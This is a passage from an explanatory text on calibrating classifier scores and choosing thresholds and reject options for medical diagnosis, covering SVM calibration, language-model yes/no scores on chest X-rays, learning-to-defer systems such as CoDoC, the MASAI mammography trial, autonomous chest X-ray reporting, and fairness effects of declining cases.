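The procedure trains six SVMs instead of one. The time to train scikit-learn's standard SVM grows at least with the square of the number of patients. If it grows exactly with the square, each of the five extra SVMs takes 64% as long as the final one, so the procedure takes about four times as long as training the final SVM alone.

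The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it fits badly if the real relationship has another shape. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a series of steps that can only go up as the score rises, but it needs more patients to place the steps reliably. Neither method can recover information that the SVM has lost. If patients with a 10% and a 40% probability all score −1, and the two groups are equally large, either method can at best give everyone 25%. Those probabilities are calibrated, but a clinic with a threshold of 30% would still miss the whole 40% group.

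### Pairwise coupling

Platt scaling converts one score at a time. Wu, Lin and Weng (2004) showed how to combine the results of one-versus-one SVMs into a set of probabilities that add up to one. A Platt curve for each pair of labels first estimates r(i, j), the probability of label i given that the patient has either i or j. If the estimates agreed perfectly, the final probabilities would satisfy:

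r(j, i) × p(i) = r(i, j) × p(j)

Suppose the pairwise estimates give "no disease" a probability of 0.6 against the aorta and 0.75 against the first iliac, and give the aorta 0.67 against the first iliac. Probabilities of 0.50 for "no disease", 0.33 for the aorta and 0.17 for the first iliac fit all three estimates. Real estimates usually contradict each other, so the method chooses the probabilities that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides.

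Four labels need six curves, one for each pair, and the 91 classes of the brain-tumour classifier would need 4,095, many of them fitted to very few samples. The pairwise estimates can also be meaningless. The SVM that separates the aorta from the first iliac is trained without any healthy patients, but it still produces an estimate for a healthy patient, and that estimate affects the patient's final probabilities.

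### A weighted SVM for each threshold

A developer can also move the point at which the SVM's ideal score changes sign. If each ill patient counts w times in training, the ideal score is positive when w × p is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + w)

Setting w to (1 − t)/t makes the SVM's decision change exactly at a probability of t, so for a threshold of 10%, each ill patient counts nine times. For the arteries, three such SVMs can each test whether one disease's probability is above t, and the patient receives "no disease" if all three scores are negative.

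If t is at least 50%, the rule is then complete, because two mutually exclusive diseases cannot both have a probability above 50%. With t at 10%, a patient with a 30% probability for the aorta and 15% for the first iliac passes both tests, and the signs of the scores don't show which disease is more probable. A separate SVM trained only on patients with one of those two diseases can decide between them, since its ideal score changes sign where they are equally probable. Six SVMs, three weighted and three pairwise, therefore reproduce the default-class rule for three arteries without calculating any probabilities.

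This method fixes the threshold during training, so a clinic that changes how heavily it weighs a missed diagnosis has to retrain the three weighted SVMs. SVMs trained for different thresholds can also give inconsistent results. One may place a patient's risk above 20% while another places it below 10%.

### The scikit-learn option that is going away

Many developers have obtained SVM probabilities by turning on scikit-learn's `probability` option, which runs Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation and, for several labels, pairwise coupling. The option was deprecated in June 2026 and will be removed in version 1.11 because its code isn't safe to run in several threads at once (*Version 1.9*, 2026). The recommended replacement is scikit-learn's general calibration tool, which can also fit its curve to scores from held-out patients and then use an SVM trained on all patients.

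The manual had already warned that the probabilities can disagree with the predicted label. The program labels a patient by the sign of the score, but the Platt curve doesn't have to give 0.5 at a score of zero. If a is 2 and b is −0.6, a patient with a score of 0.2 receives the label "disease" but a disease probability of 0.45. With several labels, the one with the highest score may not have the highest probability. A program that uses a default-class rule should therefore use the probabilities both to choose the disease and to compare with t, and ignore the SVM's own label.

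scikit-learn also warns that the probabilities are meaningless on very small datasets. Its advice to users who need a measure of confidence but not a probability is to use the raw scores.

### Training the reject option into the SVM

Chow's rule declines to classify a patient when no label's probability is above 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining relative to that of an error. Several methods build this rule into training, so the score directly shows whether to decline.

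Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) changed the hinge loss for problems with two labels by making it (1 − c)/c times as steep for scores on the wrong side of zero, or four times as steep when c is 0.2. The ideal score then has three values instead of two: −1 when the probability of disease is below c, 0 when it is between c and 1 − c, and +1 when it is above 1 − c. The program gives no diagnosis for patients whose scores are close to zero.

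Grandvalet and colleagues (2008) proposed a similar loss, the double hinge. It replaces the smooth curve of the logistic loss with two straight lines, which touch the curve at the two probabilities where the decision should change, and a flat section at zero. These probabilities need not be symmetrical, so a clinic can use different limits for clearing a patient and for naming a disease.

A simpler idea is to train two ordinary SVMs with different weights, one that clears patients cautiously and one that names disease cautiously, and decline when they disagree. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, point out that the boundaries of two separately trained classifiers can cross. On the far side of the crossing, the cautious test for disease is positive and the cautious test for health is also positive, so the program has no sensible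 answer. Their method trains both boundaries together:

1. Make two copies of every training patient and add one extra measurement, which is 0 in one copy and a constant, h, in the other.
2. In the copies with 0, give errors on ill patients a weight of 4 and errors on healthy patients a weight of 1. In the copies with h, swap the weights.
3. Train a single SVM on all the copies.
4. Score a new patient twice, once with each value of the extra measurement. Name the disease if both scores are positive, answer "no disease" if both are negative, and decline otherwise.

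The extra measurement shifts the boundary without rotating it, so a linear SVM gives two parallel boundaries. With these weights, the boundaries are meant to fall at probabilities of 20% and 80%, the limits in Chow's rule when c is 0.2. The method doubles the size of the training set, so a standard SVM takes at least four times as long to train.

Most methods that avoid probabilities work only for two labels. The method of Charoenphakdee and colleagues works for any number of labels. It trains a separate classifier for each label to test whether the label's probability exceeds the fixed threshold of 1 − c. Each classifier weights the loss by c for patients who have its label and by 1 − c for patients who don't, so its output changes sign where the label's probability is 1 − c. If c is 0.2, a patient without the label counts four times as much as a patient with it.

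Their method works with the hinge loss and many others. In their experiments, some losses that cannot estimate probabilities had an advantage when the training data contained wrong labels, which are common in medical records. Replacing 1 − c with t and removing the classifier for "no disease" gives the same set of weighted SVMs as above.

Developers can also keep the SVM unchanged and choose two cut-offs on its raw score from the ROC curve. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite evidence that this approach is equivalent in theory to Chow's rule but has done better on real data, where estimated probabilities contain errors. Their method lets the user set separate caps on the shares of ill and healthy people that the classifier declines to label. It needs neither probabilities nor error costs, but it handles only two labels.

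### Brain tumours, before and after calibration

The best evidence that a calibrated SVM can compete with other classifiers comes from the brain-tumour data described in the previous section, which has 2,801 samples from 91 classes. *Machine learning workflows to estimate class probabilities for precision cancer diagnostics* (Maros, Capper and colleagues, 2020) compared SVMs, random forests, boosted trees and elastic net, a form of logistic regression that ignores most of the measurements. It tested each classifier on its own and with several calibration methods.

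Before any recalibration, elastic net had the best-calibrated probabilities. With calibration added, the best combination was a linear SVM followed by ridge-penalised multinomial logistic regression, and a tuned random forest with the same calibration was close behind. This regression was the most effective calibrator for every type of classifier. Unlike Platt scaling, it uses a patient's scores for all the classes at once, so it can handle a patient who scores highly for two of them. For 91 classes it must estimate more than 8,000 weights from 2,801 samples, and the ridge penalty keeps those weights small enough to be usable.

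The SVM's success with brain tumours may not extend to the arteries. Brain-tumour classes mostly have distinct methylation patterns, so the right class often has a probability close to 1, and it matters little that the hinge loss distinguishes poorly between probabilities below one half. Healthy and narrowed arteries produced very similar measurements, and most of the difficult decisions about them involve probabilities between 10% and 50%. The methods also differed in running time, from less than 15 minutes to five days.

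Jones and colleagues' claim therefore holds for raw SVM scores but not for SVMs in general. They could easily have tested a calibrated SVM, since they had thousands of simulated patients and only three diseases. It might have beaten the logistic regression they used, given its better results on single arteries, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Random forests and neural networks

Jones and colleagues also classed random forests as non-probabilistic. A forest's raw score for a label is often the share of its trees that vote for that label. These shares add up to one and have a common scale, so a default-class rule can use them, but a 40% share doesn't necessarily mean a 40% probability. Each tree trains on a random selection of patients and measurements, so a few trees get even an easy case wrong. With 91 classes, these wrong votes spread over many labels, and a class with 40%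 of the votes can be right almost every time.

This is why the brain-tumour program applies its 0.9 cut-off to calibrated scores. In contrast, Kodama and colleagues' forest classifier for mild cognitive impairment, which had only two labels, was well calibrated without any correction.

Neural networks usually train with a version of the logistic loss, so their ideal scores do determine the class probabilities. But a flexible network can label all its training patients correctly, and it can then reduce the loss further by increasing its scores, which makes it too confident about new patients.

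Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by the same number before the softmax step. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.94, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.74. The developer chooses the number that best fits held-out patients. The order of the labels for each patient stays the same, so the method cannot correct a network that ranks the wrong disease first.

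### Thresholds on a language model's answers

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" to a medical question also has a score, even if the user never sees it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, turned two of these into a score:

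score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model that always gives the more probable answer uses a threshold of 0.5. Researchers tested this threshold on MedGemma, Google's medical model for text and images, with 668 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled. They asked about each finding separately and used 234 other X-rays to choose a better threshold, the one with the highest Youden index.

The score separated normal from abnormal X-rays well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.921. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the model called every image abnormal. The best threshold was 0.005.

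| Finding | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | Chosen threshold | Sensitivity / specificity at chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 0% / 100% | 0.005 | 94.5% / 69.6% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 70.0% / 90.0% | 0.072 | 85.0% / 79.2% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 99.4% / 10.8% | 0.899 | 74.0% / 81.9% |

In the first row, "normal" is the label being scored, so the new threshold gives a false alarm for 5.5% of normal X-rays and misses 30.4% of abnormal ones. This is much better than calling everything abnormal, but few clinics would accept sending home three in ten patients with an abnormal X-ray. If the scores follow the bell-curve model used earlier for the arteries, reducing misses to 5% would raise false alarms to about 36%.

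The wording of the prompt may explain part of the problem. The model had to answer "no" if the image contradicted the statement or was indeterminate, so "no" was the default class. A doubtful image therefore counted as healthy when the statement described a disease, and as abnormal when it described a normal X-ray. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings, which fits this explanation, although the researchers did not test other wordings.

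The scores also have no common scale, like those of separate SVMs. A score of 0.2 is well above the cut-off for fluid around the lungs, while 0.8 is below the cut-off for support devices, so a default-class rule that picked the finding with the highest raw score would often pick the wrong one. Recalibrating each score on held-out patients should help, as it does for SVMs, but Wienholt and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions.

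Asking the model to write down a probability worked less well than using its scores. The area under the curve, averaged over all the findings in these X-rays, was 0.743 for the written probabilities and 0.819 for the scores. A new threshold also cannot help a model that doesn't recognise the disease. MedGemma's area under the curve for glaucoma on photographs of the retina was 0.494, no better than guessing.

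Models trained specifically to give probabilities seem to need local thresholds too. Wienholt and colleagues cite a benchmark of one such model, Jev, on 37 datasets. Its yes-or-no probabilities ranked cases well, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff for them.

The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It may also work less well with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning may have pushed the probability close to 0 or 1 by the final word. As with any threshold, the developer needs confirmed cases to set it. None of the 234 X-rays showed a fracture, so the researchers could not choose a threshold for that finding.

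## What happens to the patients a classifier declines

A reject option lowers the error rate among the patients who get a label, but the declined patients still need a diagnosis. They benefit only if someone skilled at reading such cases reviews theirs in time.

### A thousand scans and a hundred expert readings

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day, 50 of them from ill patients. A classifier labels 850 scans and misses 2 of the 20 ill patients among them. It declines the other 150 scans, 30 of them from ill patients. If it had to label those too, it would miss 10 of the 30 ill patients, whereas experts would miss 3. But the hospital's experts can read only 100 scans a day.

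| What happens to the 150 declined scans | Ill patients missed per day |
|---|---|
| The classifier labels them all | 12 |
| Experts read them all | 5 |
| Experts read 100 at random, and nobody follows up the rest | 14 |
| Experts read 100 at random, and the classifier labels the rest | about 7 |

If nobody follows up the unread scans, the hospital misses more disease than it would without a reject option. If those scans wait instead, the queue grows by 50 a day, and after 20 working days it holds ten days of expert work. Such queues already exist in the UK, where about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report and there are 30% fewer radiologists than needed, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

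The hospital can move its thresholds until the classifier declines only 100 scans, but some programs have to defer far more cases than that. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, a program that looked for other illnesses in patients' records had to defer about half of the patients to raise its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82. Two papers from 2026, *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for limited staff and tired readers.

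### Estimating who is likelier to be right

Chow's rule considers only how sure the classifier is. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the clinician is to be right. Suppose a program has a 70% chance of being right about each of two scans, and a radiologist has a 95% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would decline both, but learning to defer would pass on only the first. If an error costs 1 and a reading costs d, the program should defer when:

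P(clinician right) − P(program right) > d

To estimate this difference, developers need cases with a confirmed diagnosis, the program's score and a clinician's independent opinion.

CoDoC, a system from Google, uses exactly those three items. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed it to work with any finished diagnostic program, because hospitals usually can't alter the programs they buy. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC works as follows:

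1. The developer chooses the diagnostic program's cut-off and decides how much sensitivity should count relative to specificity.
2. CoDoC estimates how often each score occurs together with a positive or a negative opinion from the clinician, separately for ill and healthy patients.
3. For each score, it calculates how deferring would change sensitivity and specificity, and it defers if the weighted total goes up.

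Suppose that 3% of all healthy women score just above the cut-off, where the program would report cancer, but would be cleared by a radiologist, as would 0.5% of all women with cancer. Deferring this band of scores to radiologists raises specificity by 3 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 0.5, so CoDoC defers it unless one point of sensitivity is worth more than six points of specificity. CoDoC also smooths its estimates, which helps when the data contain few cancers.

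The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in Britain, where two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Within 39 months, 414 of the women had a cancer diagnosis.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with deferral to two radiologists, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
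| CoDoC with deferral to two radiologists, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false alarms than with two radiologists, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

On chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial tuberculosis programs by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve two others that were already much better than the radiologists. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test patients and allowing up to ten separate deferral bands, it barely improved on those two programs. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

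All of these results assume that radiologists would read a deferred scan just as they had read it years earlier, when no program was involved.

Later work has had mixed results. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without a program's help. The program alone was right for 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone for 91.9%, and radiologists with its help for 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, which assigns each case to either the program or a radiologist, reached 92.0%. Adding a third option, which gives a radiologist the scan along with the program's findings, raised accuracy to 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases.

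A version given only the finding to check, and no information about the scan, also reached 97.5%. It must have chosen the same reader for every scan it checked for a given finding, and a hospital could write those choices down as a short list. The researchers also pooled several radiologists' opinions, whereas a deferred patient usually gets one.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

The strongest evidence for sorting patients this way comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. It randomly assigned them to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with a program called Transpara. The program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Two radiologists read the scans that score 10, and one reads the rest. The radiologists see the score and, if it is 8 or higher, the program's marks on suspicious areas.

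An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), shows where the cancers were among the first 39,996 women in the program's group:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 |

The program gave no score for the other 306 scans. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the group screened with the program, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. They also found more cancers with the program, 244 compared with 203.

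*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that surfaced in the two years after screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the program's group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but the 12% fall in the headlines could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

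The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, and that 82 and 93 cancers, respectively, surfaced afterwards. Screening with the program therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists might have found some at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised the same concern because the program's group had more in situ cancers (60 against 38), which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Results from later screening rounds should help settle this.

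In MASAI, clearing the low-risk scans (scores 1 to 7) without a radiologist would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans that found similar figures, with about 70% fewer readings and 2.7% of the cancers missed. But 114 of the 440 women whom radiologists called back after a single reading had reported a symptom, such as a lump. The program uses only the image, so these women would need another route to a doctor.

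The trial used one reading centre, one make of machine and mostly experienced radiologists. England began a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

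### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some programs report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They reverse the usual default by sending every scan to a radiologist unless they classify it as normal with near certainty. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of such programs. The table uses the counts from five of them.

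| Setting | Scans | Cleared without a radiologist | Share of abnormal scans missed | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 77 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 50 |
| South Korean health checks | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 7 |
| Visa checks, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

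For Denmark the review gives 28%, which is the share of normal scans that the program cleared.

The last column can be misleading when few scans are abnormal. The programs in India and the Emirates both missed about one abnormal scan per 1,000 cleared, but the Indian program missed a third of all its abnormal scans. Only 3 scans in 1,000 there were abnormal, so clearing every scan without examining it would have missed 3 per 1,000.

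The review gives most prominence to a Russian study of 575,549 scans, in which the program cleared 54.8% and missed 290 abnormal ones. Vasilev was the first author of both the study and the review. The review's counts for the study include no false alarms and imply that 45% of scans were abnormal, although the review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. The review probably counts every scan sent to a radiologist as abnormal, which would inflate the reported sensitivity of 99.9%. If the true share of abnormal scans was within the usual range, the program missed between 0.25% and 5% of them. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these programs are ready for clinical practice, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective.

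Nash and colleagues are more cautious. They report sensitivities above 99% only at specificities of 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still read a third or more of the normal scans. A program from Oxipit has European approval to report normal X-rays on its own, but British rules require a human to sign every report. Nash and colleagues also point out that some patients with a normal X-ray, such as a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, may still need a CT scan.

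Hospitals usually check reports by having a second radiologist look at some of them, and Nash and colleagues suggest doing the same with a random sample of cleared scans. By the same calculation that gave 59 cases for a 5% limit, a radiologist would have to read about 3,000 cleared scans without finding a miss to show that the program misses at most one per 1,000. Nash and colleagues would also routinely send radiologists some normal scans, because people who see only difficult cases may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like.

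### How people respond when a program declines

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people work differently on cases a program has declined to label. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, all of which the program had declined to label, with one of four messages.

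| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The program declined | 61.9% |
| The program's guess | about 56% (derived) |
| Both | about 59% (derived) |

People may have concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. The guess did the most harm when it was wrong. People who saw only the guess were then right 41.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program was wrong on half of them. Its error rate was slightly lower across all the photographs it declined, so the results probably exaggerate the harm a little.

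Individual volunteers had correctly labelled about 96% of ordinary photographs from these cameras. A hospital therefore can't use its clinicians' average accuracy to predict their accuracy on declined cases.

Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over to other tasks, and a later experiment with clinicians supports that doubt. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospital patients described in written cases. Their accuracy was 66% without a program, 56% when the program showed them a wrong prediction and 64% when it withheld that prediction and told them it had done so. But compared with having no program, clinicians who knew it had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. Some may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. A message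 such as "not assessed: read as if no program were in use" might prevent that, but it would need testing.

Showing radiologists a program's output did no visible harm in MASAI, where the false-positive rate hardly changed. Lång and colleagues even hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to call a woman back and a high score would make them more likely to. They warn that radiologists could rely on the program more over time.

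### Who bears the errors

Declining uncertain cases can help one group of patients and harm another. Suppose a program has learned to recognise fluid around the lungs partly from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It will then often classify patients who have fluid but no drain as healthy, with high confidence. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 ill patients in each group.

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
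|---|---|---|
| Confident cases | 800, of which 2% wrong | 600, of which 25% wrong |
| Doubtful cases | 200, of which 20% wrong | 400, of which 15% wrong |
| Error rate if the program labels everyone | 5.6% | 21.0% |
| Error rate if it declines doubtful cases | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| Error rate for all patients if clinicians read the declined cases and get 5% wrong | 2.6% | 17.0% |

For the two groups combined, declining cases lowers the error rate among labelled patients from 13.3% to 11.9%, which hides the rise in the second group's error rate. The second group does benefit once clinicians read the declined cases, but proportionally less than the first, and twice as many of its patients have to wait.

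In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on real image and text data, including chest X-rays. Declining more cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell. When they first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group, declining cases raised accuracy in all of them.

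Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often ill patients received the label "no finding". This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the American insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. If doctors had under-diagnosed some groups, the test labels would contain the same mistakes, so the study could not measure how much of the gap the classifiers caused.

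The objection doesn't establish how large the gap is, and a hospital that clears scans automatically would still need to check each group separately. That would take 3,000 readings per group from a random sample of cleared scans. MASAI can't be used for this, because it didn't record race or ethnicity.

Deferral can also narrow a performance gap. In the British mammograms, the program raised more false alarms than radiologists did among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women without being given their age and recovered much of the lost specificity, though it did not outperform the radiologists.

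### When there is little time to hand over

Cars that drive themselves on motorways also have a reject option. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car signals the driver to take over when it meets a situation it can't handle. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time. If a crash is imminent, the car takes emergency action itself, because a driver who has been looking elsewhere could not react in time.

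A hospital can include the time available in its cost of declining. The earlier example put the cost of a miss at 20, a false alarm at 1 and declining at 0.5, and the classifier declined when the probability of disease, p, was between 2.5% and 50%. Suppose that at night no radiologist is available until morning, and that the wait costs an ill patient 5. Declining then costs 0.5 + 5p. The label "no disease" is better than declining when:

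20p < 0.5 + 5p

p < 3.3%

Naming the disease is better than declining when:

1 − p < 0.5 + 5p

p > 8.3%

A patient with a 20% probability of disease would wait for a radiologist during the day, but at night the classifier should report the disease so that the emergency doctor can act at once. Once the loss assigned to an ill patient's wait reaches 9.5, nearly half the loss for a miss, the classifier should not decline anyone.
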